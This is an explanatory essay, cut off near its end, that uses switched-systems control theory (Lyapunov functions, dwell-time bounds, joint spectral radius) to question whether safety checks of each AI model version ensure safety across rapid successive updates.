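# Why per-version safety checks may not ensure safety under frequent model updates

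## How AI models are updated and checked, and what a switched system is

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude is a series of models released under one name. The company trains a model, tests it, releases it, and within weeks or months replaces it with another that it has tested in much the same way. Switched-systems theory, a branch of control theory (the mathematics of keeping machines and processes at a desired setting), gives a reason to question whether the whole series is safe just because every model in it passed its tests. One of the theory's central results is that a system that alternates between several rules of behaviour may move further and further from rest, even if each rule alone would bring it to rest.

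Whether anything of the kind can happen with AI models depends on what an update changes and on what survives it.

### What an update changes

The most visible update is a new set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to determine how a model responds to an input. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its customers moved from one set of weights to another. But a model's behaviour also depends on what surrounds the weights, which companies change on a separate schedule.

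One part of a model's surroundings is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes periodic updates to the prompt in the Claude apps, which do not apply to developers who use the same model through its programming interface. The same weights can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the programming interface on the same day. Several versions of the prompt are in use at once, and for current models Anthropic publishes only one of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, found that no other major laboratory publishes the prompts for its chat products.

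Updates can also change a model's tools. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 28 May 2026 the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, and in the same update removed canvas, a writing and coding feature, from that model. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic expanded Claude's link to Microsoft 365 in July. Claude could previously only search and read through the link, but it can now also send email and edit files once an administrator consents. This may matter more for safety than a small change to the weights, because Claude's mistakes can now result in sent emails as well as wrong answers.

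Finally, filters are safeguards that block or divert certain requests. Filters alone can distinguish two products, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the two as one underlying model in the prompt text reproduced in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*. Fable has extra safety measures for abilities with both harmless and harmful uses, while Mythos lacks them and is available only to approved organisations.

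### What a per-version check consists of

A per-version check is a safety evaluation of one model version, done before or at its release, without regard to the versions before and after it. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, a model it announced in September 2026, shows the usual steps. OpenAI first tested the candidate without its production safeguards to measure the model's own abilities. Two of the tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for cybersecurity. OpenAI also used evaluations by outside experts. It then compared the results with its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, and concluded that Astra met the policy's Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

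Astra launched in stages. 9to5Mac reported that a limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow over the coming days.

Companies that build on other firms' models often run their own checks. Under its *Model Migration Process*, the software company GitLab has its teams evaluate a new model, turn it on gradually behind a feature flag (a setting that exposes a change to some users before others), watch its performance and make adjustments. When a supplier discontinues a model, GitLab aims to finish the move at least two to four weeks before the cutoff. GitLab therefore has to switch by the supplier's cutoff date, whatever the results of its evaluation.

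All of these checks examine one model at a time. OpenAI compares Astra's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but neither score depends on one model having replaced the other. Benchmark tasks also normally lack the history that a customer's account has built up after a year of use.

### How fast versions arrive and how fast users move

Between 5 February and 7 October 2026, Anthropic announced eleven model launches, one every 24 days on average. The shortest gap was six days, between Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. These launches belong to several product lines. A customer who always uses the newest Opus would have used five models, changing about every eight weeks: Opus 4.6 in February, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September. Some companies update a single product much more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described an update cycle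 as short as five hours.

Users sometimes switch back to a model they used before. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Anyone who adopted it on the first day used it for three days, something else for nineteen, and then Fable 5 again.

The best figures on how quickly users move to new models come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to the models they choose. The *AI Gateway production index* covers seven months of traffic, to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6, launched on 17 February, took most of the Sonnet line's traffic within its first full month, although the older Sonnets were still available. Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April, had nearly a quarter of the Opus line's traffic for that month. In November, *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported a later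 Vercel figure of a six-week half-life for AI models, with most traffic running on models less than two months old.

Vercel sells a service that makes changing models easy, and its customers have chosen that service, so these numbers probably overstate the pace elsewhere. They still show that replacing old models with new ones is only part of how traffic moves between models. Teams that send more than ten million requests a month regularly use 35 different models on average. About 3.5% of all requests succeed only after a fallback, in which the first attempt fails and the gateway resends the request by another route. Several versions from the same developer are also in use at once. The data company Databricks, in usage figures updated on 2 November 2026, lists six named Anthropic models and six from OpenAI in use among its customers, plus a category for older models from each.

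### The vocabulary of switched systems

Control theorists have a compact description for a system whose rule of behaviour changes while it runs. A switched system, as *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) defines it, is a family of subsystems together with a switching signal that determines which subsystem is active at each instant. The subsystems are the modes. In symbols,

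dx/dt = f<sub>σ(t)</sub>(x)

where x is the state, σ(t) is the mode active at time t, and f gives that mode's rule for how the state changes from moment to moment.

A car with an automatic gearbox, on cruise control set to 100 km/h, is an example of a switched system. Each gear is a mode, because the same throttle setting accelerates the car more in a low gear than in a high one. The state is whatever persists through a gear change and affects what happens next. Here it consists of two numbers, the speed error (how far the car's speed is from 100 km/h) and the throttle correction that the controller has built up beyond what the current gear needs to hold 100 km/h. The switching signal is the record of which gear was engaged at each moment.

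A mode is stable if the system returns to the desired condition after a disturbance and, when the disturbance is small, stays near that condition while it recovers. Suppose a gust slows the car to 95. The controller adds throttle, and the speed climbs, overshoots a little, and settles at 100. If that happens in third gear with no gear change, third gear is stable.

The speed error alone is not enough to prove that the car settles, because it does not shrink steadily. It reaches zero as the car passes 100, then grows again during the overshoot. A better measure adds the square of the speed error to the square of the throttle correction, with the second square multiplied by a suitable constant. Right after the gust, the speed error is 5 and the correction is zero, so the total is 25. As the car passes 100, the speed error is zero, but the total might still be 16 because of the throttle correction.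 In a simple model of the car, this total keeps falling as long as the gear stays the same, apart from a momentary pause whenever the speed is exactly 100, so the car must settle. A quantity like this, which is computed from the state and falls while a mode runs, is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It can be used to prove that the mode is stable without tracing every possible drive.

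The right constant depends on the gear. A given throttle correction changes the speed more in a low gear, so it has to count for more there. At the instant of a gear change, the car's speed and throttle correction stay the same, but the number that measures the disturbance can jump.

Here is how the terms carry over to a deployed model.

| Term | Car on cruise control | Deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
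| Mode | The gear | One combination of weights, system prompt, tools and filters |
| State | Speed error and built-up throttle correction | Stored memory, open conversations, files the model has edited, users' habits |
| Switching signal | Which gear was engaged when | Which combination served a particular user when |
| Stable | The speed returns to 100 after a gust | After a disturbance, such as a false entry in memory, behaviour returns to what is acceptable |
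| Lyapunov function | The weighted sum of squares | No established equivalent |

The upper rows fit quite well. The modes are easy to identify, and the state clearly exists. Since 10 July 2026, Anthropic has kept Claude's memory as separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations and that outlast any one version. Versions also differ in how they use what they inherit. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The switching signal also exists, but it differs from user to user, and nobody outside the company can fully reconstruct it because of unpublished prompts and automatic fallbacks.

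The analogy is harder to apply in the lower rows. The standard theory assumes that all modes share one desired condition, as every gear shares the target of 100 km/h, and that someone can measure the distance from it. "Acceptable behaviour" is not yet a measurable quantity. The theorems also start from modes known to be stable, but passing a per-version check establishes something different and usually weaker. ExploitBench, for example, measures what a model can do, not whether a model given a corrupted memory file returns to good behaviour or builds on the corruption.

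### If every version passes, what follows about the sequence?

Even if every version of a model passes its safety checks, a series of updates can still end badly because small losses add up, because the checks missed faults, or because switching between versions itself causes instability. These problems call for different remedies, but discussions of rapid AI releases easily confuse them.

Small, lasting damage can add up across versions even when each version passes its check. Suppose the check allows a version to spoil up to 1% of the correct entries in a user's memory, and no version repairs earlier damage. If eleven versions in a row, as many as Anthropic launched in those eight months, each spoil the full 1%, then 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%, of the originally correct entries end up wrong. This can happen even if every check is accurate, because no limit was set for the total.

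Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 2% chance of letting a seriously faulty version through. Over eleven independent releases, the chance that at least one faulty version gets through is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. Real releases are not independent, because a company reuses many of its tests, and a blind spot in a reused test affects the check on every version. If the chance per release is still 2%, this dependence makes it more likely that no faulty version gets through, but also more likely that several get through if one does.

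Switching between versions can cause instability even if no version is faulty or does lasting damage on its own. In the car example, suppose the gearbox shifts down whenever the built-up throttle correction peaks and shifts up whenever the speed error peaks. A correction that would have a mild effect in high gear has a strong one in low gear, so the car overshoots its target speed. If the gears differ enough and the car is slow to settle, each swing is larger than the last, even though the car would settle if left in either gear. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes this mechanism in terms of energy, which switching adds and the stable modes need time to dissipate.

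The switched-systems result covers only this instability, which differs from the other failures in what would happen if releases stopped and the newest version stayed in place. An instability due to switching would fade, because the version left running is stable and would have time to take effect. That is why the theory's standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time in each mode, for which there is a formula. Memory entries spoiled by earlier versions, however, would stay spoiled, and a faulty version, if it were the newest, would keep doing harm for as long as it ran. Slower releases would give faults fewer chances to pass the checks, but the risk would fall only in proportion to the number of releases, and no interval between them would bring it to zero.

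## How modes that are each stable can combine into instability

In the gearbox example, badly timed shifts made each swing of the car's speed larger than the last. We can calculate such growth exactly in a smaller example. Its state is two numbers, x and y, which are both zero at rest, and time passes in steps.

In mode A, each step halves y. It also halves x and then adds twice the old value of y to it. Mode B follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. As matrices, where the first inner bracket gives the recipe for the new x and the second the recipe for the new y, the modes are

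A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Suppose a disturbance moves the state to x = 0, y = 1. The table shows how the state then changes under mode A alone, and under A and B in turn.

| Step | Mode A throughout (x, y) | A and B in turn (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |
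| 5 | 0.63, 0.03 | 40.38, 9.53 |
| 6 | 0.38, 0.02 | 20.19, 85.52 |
| 10 | 0.04, 0.001 | 406, 1,721 |

Mode A alone brings the state back to rest, and so does mode B, since it is the mirror image of A. When the system alternates between them, a disturbance soon grows by a factor of about 4.49 every two steps.

### Holding each mode for longer

To see what longer holds do, let each mode run for k steps before the switch. Every step of A halves all the entries of the matrix and adds another 4 to the corner, so k steps of A amount to 0.5<sup>k</sup> × [[1, 4k], [0, 1]]. Likewise, k steps of B amount to 0.5<sup>k</sup> × [[1, 0], [4k, 1]]. A full cycle, with B first and then A, is the product of the two:

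A<sup>k</sup>B<sup>k</sup> = 0.25<sup>k</sup> × [[1 + 16k², 4k], [4k, 1]]

The long-run growth per cycle is the largest eigenvalue of this product. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a state whose direction it leaves unchanged. The two eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries and multiply to its determinant. Leaving out the factor 0.25<sup>k</sup>, the sum here is 2 + 16k² and the determinant is (1 + 16k²) × 1 − 4k × 4k = 1. One eigenvalue is therefore tiny and the other is slightly less than 2 + 16k², so the growth factor is very nearly (2 + 16k²) / 4<sup>k</sup>.

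| Steps in each mode (k) | 2 + 16k² | 4<sup>k</sup> | Growth per full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 66 | 16 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 146 | 64 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 258 | 256 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 402 | 1,024 | 0.39 |

Doubling the hold from one step to two barely helps, because the disturbance still grows about fourfold per cycle. A disturbance still grows with a hold of four steps but decays with a hold of five. At four steps the system is unstable, but a disturbance takes about 89 cycles, or 714 steps, to double. Someone who watched ten cycles would see a rise of 8% and might well mistake it for noise.

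### Temporary growth

Both modes have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so in the long run each of them halves a disturbance at every step, but the disturbance can grow at first. Under mode A alone, the distance from rest (the square root of x² + y²) starts at 1, rises to 2.06, and then falls to 2.02, 1.51, 1.002 and 0.63, so it takes five steps to drop below its starting value.

The usual definition of stability allows a disturbance to grow before it decays. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, call a system exponentially stable if its distance from rest at time t is at most M e<sup>−βt</sup> times the initial distance, where β is positive and M is at least 1. An M above 1 permits the early growth. Mode A would easily pass a test that ran it for twenty steps and recorded only the final state, because less than a ten-thousandth of the original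 disturbance would remain. Such a test would not detect that the disturbance doubled at the first step.

That doubling does no harm as long as mode A keeps running, because in that mode y feeds x but x feeds nothing, so the enlarged x dies away. In mode B, x feeds y. If B takes over while x is still large, y grows larger, and if A then takes over before y dies away, x grows larger still. Neither mode contains the whole loop from y to x and back to y, so testing either mode alone cannot detect it.

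The growth factors in the table follow directly from the temporary growth. A can multiply the size of a disturbance by at most 2.118 in one step, 2.031 in two, 1.510 in three, 1.004 in four and 0.627 in five. The growth factors per cycle are the squares of these numbers because B mirrors A, so the alternation settles into a pattern in which every hold begins with the disturbance it enlarges most. Five steps shrink even that disturbance, so no schedule with holds of at least five steps can produce lasting growth, which is the idea behind a dwell time.

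Temporary growth alone does not make a pair of modes dangerous. Suppose B is replaced by a mode A′ = [[0.5, −2], [0, 0.5]], which enlarges disturbances just as much as A does. Now y halves at every step whichever mode is active, so its effect on x shrinks too. After n steps in any order, the corner entry of the product is at most 4n × 0.5<sup>n</sup>, which goes to zero. A and A′ are upper triangular, meaning that they have only zeros below the diagonal. Shorten and colleagues describe families of such matrices as no harder to check than a single mode. They also warn that few real systems belong to this class and that small changes to the matrices can take a system out of it. The guarantee would no longer apply to A and A′ if x had any influence on y.

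Careful switching can also stabilise a system whose modes are all unstable, as Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*. Suppose one mode doubles x and quarters y, while another quarters x and doubles y. Either mode alone sends one of the numbers to infinity, but alternating them halves both numbers every two steps. If nobody controls the schedule, however, the system is guaranteed to be stable only if every mode is, because the schedule might stay in one mode for ever.

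### One measure for all modes

For mode A, x² + 16y² is a Lyapunov function. In the run under A alone, it falls from 16 to 8, 5, 2.5 and 1.06, even while the distance from rest is rising. It falls because it gives y a large weight, which already accounts for the x that y is about to produce. For mode B, the mirror image 16x² + y² is a Lyapunov function.

The problem arises when the system switches modes and one function replaces the other. After the first step of A, the state is (2, 0.5). A's function has fallen from 16 to 8, but B's function equals 64.25 at that state. One step of B then lowers B's function to about 34 but raises A's to 290. The disturbance grows even though each mode lowers its own function whenever it runs. Lin and Antsaklis also attribute such divergence to energy added by frequent switches. In this example, that energy is the jump in value at each switch.

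A common Lyapunov function is a single function of the system's state whose value falls in every mode. Its value doesn't jump at a switch, because the state is the same just before and just after. At the next step it falls whichever mode is active, so it falls at every step of every schedule, including schedules that nobody has thought of. If there are finitely many modes and each is linear, meaning that a matrix can describe it, the value must fall all the way to zero and the state must come to rest. Tests that every version of an AI model must pass are a loose counterpart.

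Modes A and B have no common Lyapunov function. For example, x² + cy² falls in mode A only if c is greater than 64/9 and in mode B only if c is less than 9/64, so no value of c works for both. No other function works either. Lin and Antsaklis require a Lyapunov function to rise without limit as the state moves away from rest. Switching modes at every step moves the state away from rest without limit, so a common function would have to rise without limit while falling at every step.

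Conversely, if a set of linear modes is stable under every schedule, then a common Lyapunov function exists, as both Lin and Antsaklis and Shorten and colleagues report. Finding that function can still be hard. Computers can search efficiently for quadratic functions, which are weighted sums of squares and products such as x² + xy + 3y², but some stable systems have no common quadratic function. Lin and Antsaklis give an example that one can picture as a damped spring whose stiffness jumps between 0.06 and 1.94. The spring is stable however the stiffness jumps, but no quadratic function decreases in both modes. The proof needs a function made of several quadratic pieces. According to Shorten and colleagues, the required function can be arbitrarily complex, so failing to find one does not show that the system is unstable.

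No search for a common quadratic function is necessary when the modes are stable and commute, meaning that running them in either order gives the same result, because such a function always exists. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, extended this to some modes that do not commute, using an algebraic condition on their matrices. A and B are far from commuting. Starting from (0, 1), one step of A and then one of B leads to (1, 4.25), but the opposite order leads to (1, 0.25).

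When no common function is available, each mode can keep its own if the schedule meets an extra condition. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proved that a state that starts near enough to rest stays near it if each mode's function is lower every time the mode restarts than when the system last left that mode. The idea later appeared in a journal as *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998). Switching between A and B at every step fails the condition, because A's function is 8 when A stops and 290 when A resumes. With the two functions above, the condition holds if each mode runs for at least seven steps at a time, although five are enough for stability. A schedule that fails the condition may therefore still be stable, and using the method requires knowing something about the schedule in advance.

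### Checking every schedule

Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, list stability under arbitrary switching as one of three basic problems in the field. For linear modes that run in steps, a single number settles it. Take every possible sequence of t modes, multiply the matrices in each sequence, and find the product that can enlarge a disturbance the most. The t-th root of that enlargement is the worst average growth per step. As t increases, it approaches a limit, which is the joint spectral radius:

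ρ = lim<sub>t→∞</sub> max ‖M<sub>t</sub> ⋯ M<sub>2</sub>M<sub>1</sub>‖<sup>1/t</sup>

Each M can be any of the modes' matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix enlarges a state. The system is stable under every schedule if and only if ρ is less than 1. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) starts from this result.

For A and B, ρ can be worked out by hand. No single step enlarges a disturbance by more than a factor of 2.118, so ρ is at most 2.118. Alternating between the modes at every step produces growth by a factor of 4.486 every two steps, equivalent to √4.486 = 2.118 per step, so ρ is also at least 2.118. Therefore ρ is 2.118, and no switching pattern produces faster long-run growth than alternating at every step.

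Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no general method can do this for every set of modes. Their theorem concerns finite sets of square matrices whose entries are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). It states that two questions about such sets are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case:

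- Is ρ less than or equal to 1?
- Is there a limit that no product of the matrices, however long, exceeds?

Both questions remain undecidable even if the set contains only two matrices.

The proof builds a loop much like the one between A and B. It starts with a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter and moves at random among a finite number of internal states, some of them accepting, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine and every threshold p, whether some word gives the machine a chance greater than p of finishing in an accepting state. Blondel and Tsitsiklis turn each letter's table of probabilities into a mode. They then add a restart mode, which multiplies the probability in the accepting states by 1/p and sends it back to the start. If some word gives a chance above p, reading that word and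 then restarting returns more than went in, so repeating the two produces unlimited growth. If no word does, all the products stay bounded. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would also solve the automaton problem, so no such algorithm exists. Finally, they combine all the modes into two larger matrices.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that whether ρ exceeds 1 is undecidable even for two matrices with only positive entries. Blondel and Tsitsiklis note, however, that boundedness is decidable when all the entries are whole numbers. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that even with whole-number entries, no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence of given modes brings every possible state to exactly zero.

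Stability requires ρ to be less than 1, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis's theorem is about whether ρ is less than or equal to 1, and they say that its bearing on stability is unclear. The two conditions differ only when ρ is exactly 1. For each length t, one can compute an upper bound on ρ from how much the products enlarge a state, and a lower bound from their eigenvalues, as with A and B above. If ρ is below 1, the upper bound eventually drops below 1 and proves stability. If ρ is above 1, the lower bound eventually rises above 1 and identifies a repeating schedule that causes growth. The calculation can go on forever only if ρ is exactly 1.

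*A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) listed as an open question whether an algorithm can always decide if ρ is less than 1. Such an algorithm would exist if Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang's finiteness conjecture were true. The conjecture held that some finite sequence of modes, repeated forever, always achieves the worst possible growth, so the borderline value of exactly 1 would eventually show up in the lower bound. Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse disproved it in 2002 for every state with more than one number, as *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (2026) recounts. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, by Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, gives a simpler proof using matrices of the same shape as A and B: a × [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and b × [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. For some values of a and b, every repeating schedule brings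 the state to rest, but some schedule that never repeats does not. Testing regular cycles, as in the table of holds above, is therefore not always enough to establish stability.

In practice, the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. With eleven modes, the number of models Anthropic launched in eight months, there are about 26 billion possible ten-step sequences. Cleverer methods avoid listing them all, but *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices* (Tsitsiklis and Blondel, 1997) shows that no algorithm can approximate ρ efficiently in every case, even for two matrices of whole numbers. The result assumes that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

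All these methods also need the matrices, and small errors in the matrices can matter a great deal. *Numerical Linear Algebra, Explained* (2026) establishes that, for a state of d numbers, a small error ε in the matrices changes ρ by at most a constant times ε<sup>1/d</sup>. If ε is 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 times the constant when d is 2, but 0.91 times the constant when d is 100, which offers almost no reassurance. Describing the state of a deployed AI model, including its stored memory, edited files and users' habits, would take far more than a hundred numbers, and nobody has even rough matrices for it.

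## How long a mode must be held before the next switch

Holds of five steps were long enough for modes A and B, but showing this required knowing both matrices and computing their powers. A more general result requires only the rate at which a disturbance dies away within a mode and the most that a switch can add to it. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear modes is stable if the switching is slow enough on average.

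### Deriving the bound

Each mode has its own Lyapunov function V and a positive decay rate λ, such that dV/dt ≤ −λV while the mode runs. After the mode has been held for a time T, V is at most e<sup>−λT</sup> times its value at the start of the hold.

At a switch, the new mode's function replaces the old mode's, and its value may be higher. The jump factor μ limits the increase, so that V<sub>new</sub>(x) ≤ μV<sub>old</sub>(x) for every state x and every pair of modes.

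Now let the system run for a time t that includes N switches. The holds add up to t however the switches divide it, so together they multiply the disturbance by at most e<sup>−λt</sup>. The switches multiply it by at most μ<sup>N</sup>. Therefore

V(t) ≤ μ<sup>N</sup> e<sup>−λt</sup> V(0) = e<sup>N ln μ − λt</sup> V(0)

The exponent falls without limit if the average time between switches, t/N, stays above

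ln μ / λ

Hespanha and Morse proved that a finite threshold exists, and *Input-to-State Stability of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) gives it in this form.

The required time is proportional to the logarithm of μ, so raising μ from 10 to 100 only doubles it. Halving the decay rate also doubles it. If μ is 1, all the modes share a common Lyapunov function, and no wait is necessary. To apply this to a deployed AI model, somebody would first have to estimate μ and the decay rate.

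### Two spirals

The formula is easy to check on a pair of modes that run in continuous time. A prime marks a rate of change.

- Mode 1: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂
- Mode 2: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

In either mode, the state follows a slowly shrinking, elongated spiral around the rest point. In mode 1, x₂ swings about 3.2 times as far as x₁, so the spiral is tall. Mode 2 has the same spiral rotated 90 degrees.

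For mode 1, take V = 10x₁² + x₂². Its rate of change is 20x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′. Substituting the two equations cancels the terms in x₁x₂ and leaves −2x₁² − 0.2x₂², which is −0.2V. For mode 2, V = x₁² + 10x₂² falls at the same rate, so λ is 0.2. At the state (0, 1), the first function equals 1 and the second equals 10. No state gives a larger ratio, so μ is 10. The bound is ln 10 / 0.2, or about 11.5 time units.

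Much shorter holds can make a disturbance grow instead of dying out. If the state starts at (1, 0) in mode 1, it makes a quarter turn in 0.497 time units and reaches (0, −3.01). If the system then switches to mode 2, another quarter turn takes the state to (−9.05, 0). Each switch comes just as the outward part of a spiral ends, so the state never travels the part that leads back in. If switching continues this way, the disturbance grows about ninefold with every two switches.

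The next table gives the long-run growth when the system alternates between the modes with equal holds.

| Time in each mode | Turns made in each hold | Growth per pair of holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | about 1/20 | 0.98 |
| 0.497 | 1/4 | 9.05 |
| 0.993 | 1/2 | 0.82 |
| 1.490 | 3/4 | 7.42 |
| 5.464 | 2¾ | 3.35 |
| 11.425 | 5¾ | 1.02 |
| 12.418 | 6¼ | 0.83 |

When each mode is held for 11.42 units, the system is still slightly unstable, and a disturbance grows by 1.8% with each pair of holds. The shortest minimum hold that makes every schedule safe is therefore between 11.42 and 11.51 units, so the formula is almost exact for this pair of modes.

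### Why faster switching is not always worse

With modes A and B, switching at every step produced the fastest growth. The spirals behave differently. Alternating every 0.1 time units is stable, although those holds are more than a hundred times shorter than the bound. The state barely moves before the other mode takes over, so it follows the average of the two:

x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 5.5x₂ and x₂′ = −5.5x₁ − 0.1x₂

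This average is a shrinking circular spiral. With equal holds, the alternation is stable for holds up to about 0.19 time units, unstable from there to about 0.80, and then stable again over some range of longer holds. Lengthening each hold from 0.1 to 0.5 would therefore make a stable system unstable. A longer hold reliably helps only if it exceeds the bound.

Lawley, Mattingly and Reed (2013), in *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs*, found the same pattern when switches come at random times. They proved that the system is stable under slow enough switching if each mode is stable, and under fast enough switching if the average of the modes is stable. They then constructed two stable modes with a stable average for which switching at some intermediate rates sends the state to infinity with probability one. With more numbers in the state, the system can alternate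 between stable and unstable any number of times as the switching rate rises.

Averaging is also one way that switching between unstable modes can produce a stable system. *Sufficient Conditions for Fast Switching Synchronization in Time Varying Network Topologies* shows how this can keep networks of oscillators in step while their connections change.

The protection lasts only while the mix of modes stays constant. Suppose the system switches between the spirals extremely fast, but alternates between periods spent 90% in mode 1 and periods spent 90% in mode 2. The average of each mix is a milder version of its dominant spiral. If the mix flips every 0.38 time units, the disturbance grows about 4.4-fold with every two flips, no matter how fast the system switches between modes within each period.

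### Sufficient, not necessary

A schedule that holds every mode for longer than the bound is certain to be stable, but a schedule with shorter holds may be stable too. For example, the disturbance still shrinks with holds of half a turn (0.993 units), which are less than a tenth of the required length. These holds work only because their timing suits these particular spirals, so a small error in the model or the clock could matter a great deal. The guarantee for holds above the bound doesn't depend on such exact timing.

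For some pairs of modes the formula also asks for more than any schedule needs. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* studies a milder pair of spirals:

A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−2, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[−0.03, 1], [−1, −0.03]]

A computer search finds Lyapunov functions that prove this pair stable if every hold lasts at least 2.1 time units. The formula gives a longer minimum of about 5.8 with V₁ = (2x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and V₂ = x₁² + x₂², for which the jump factor is √2 and the slower decay rate is 0.06.

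The search does better because it accounts for where each mode carries the state during a hold. Della Rossa (2024) explains in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds* that the exact condition for a dwell time compares the old mode's function at the start of a hold with the next mode's function at the end. The formula instead assumes the worst possible jump at every switch and applies the slower mode's decay rate to both modes. One refinement, which *Stabilizing switching signals* calls mode-dependent average dwell time, gives each mode its own requirement. For the milder spirals, the requirements are about 1.7 time units in the first mode and 5.8 in the second.

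### Allowing occasional quick switches

A fixed dwell time forbids every early switch, even a single one after a year of calm. Hespanha and Morse replaced it with a limit on the number of switches, N, in any interval of length t:

N ≤ N₀ + t/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts. Putting this limit into the derivation gives

V(t) ≤ μ<sup>N₀</sup> e<sup>−(λ − ln μ/τ)t</sup> V(0)

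The burst can multiply V by a one-off factor of up to μ<sup>N₀</sup>, but it doesn't change the long-run rate of decay. With the first pair of spirals, a τ of 15 makes V shrink at a rate of about 0.047, so it halves about every 15 time units. An N₀ of 3 can first multiply V by up to 1,000, which is roughly a factor of 32 in distance because V is a squared measure. *Stabilizing switching signals* describes N₀ as a number of reserve switches. If something like this applied to AI releases, the launch, suspension and return of Fable 5 within 22 days would have used some of the reserve.

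A minimum hold time can guarantee stability when an average of the same length does not. The milder spirals are stable if every hold lasts at least 2.1 time units, but *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* gives an unstable schedule whose holds average 2.9. It holds the first mode for 1.11 units and the second for 4.71, and the disturbance grows by about 10% per cycle. The second mode damps disturbances too weakly for its long holds to make up for the short ones. The bound ln μ/λ works as either a minimum or an average, but a shorter dwell time found by a sharper method may be safe only as a strict minimum.

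### Fresh disturbances and faulty modes

So far the system has had one disturbance to recover from. In practice new ones keep arriving, and then a schedule that only just meets the bound performs badly. Dey, Basu and Jagtap (2026), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Unknown Switched Nonlinear Systems within Compact Sets*, extend the derivation to this case. If outside disturbances add to V at a rate of up to R, and every hold lasts at least τ, then in the long run V just after a switch is at most

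(μR/λ) / (1 − μe<sup>−λτ</sup>)

For the first pair of spirals, this limit is 539R when each mode is held for 12 time units and 61R when each is held for 20. Both schedules are stable, but the limit is almost nine times higher with the shorter holds.

A mode may also turn out to be unstable after all. Tanwani gives a condition for this case too, and its simplest form follows from the same arithmetic. Let V grow at rate g while a faulty mode runs, and let η be the fraction of time spent in such modes. The system is still stable if

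(1 + g/λ)η + (ln μ/λ)/τ < 1

Suppose that g equals λ and that τ is 23 time units, twice the bound for the spirals. The system can then spend just under a quarter of its time in faulty modes and remain stable. Switching slowly between good modes allows for some time in faulty ones, but a faulty mode needs a maximum holding time, because a minimum would only prolong the harm.

### When no wait is long enough

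The derivation assumed that the same λ and μ apply to every state, however far from rest. Such numbers exist for any finite set of stable linear modes, but not always for nonlinear ones, and Tanwani calls the requirement of a shared μ very restrictive.

Della Rossa and Tanwani (2022), in *Instability of Dwell-Time Constrained Switched Nonlinear Systems*, show what can go wrong. They take two stable spirals much like the ones above and change how fast the state moves along the paths, but not the paths themselves.

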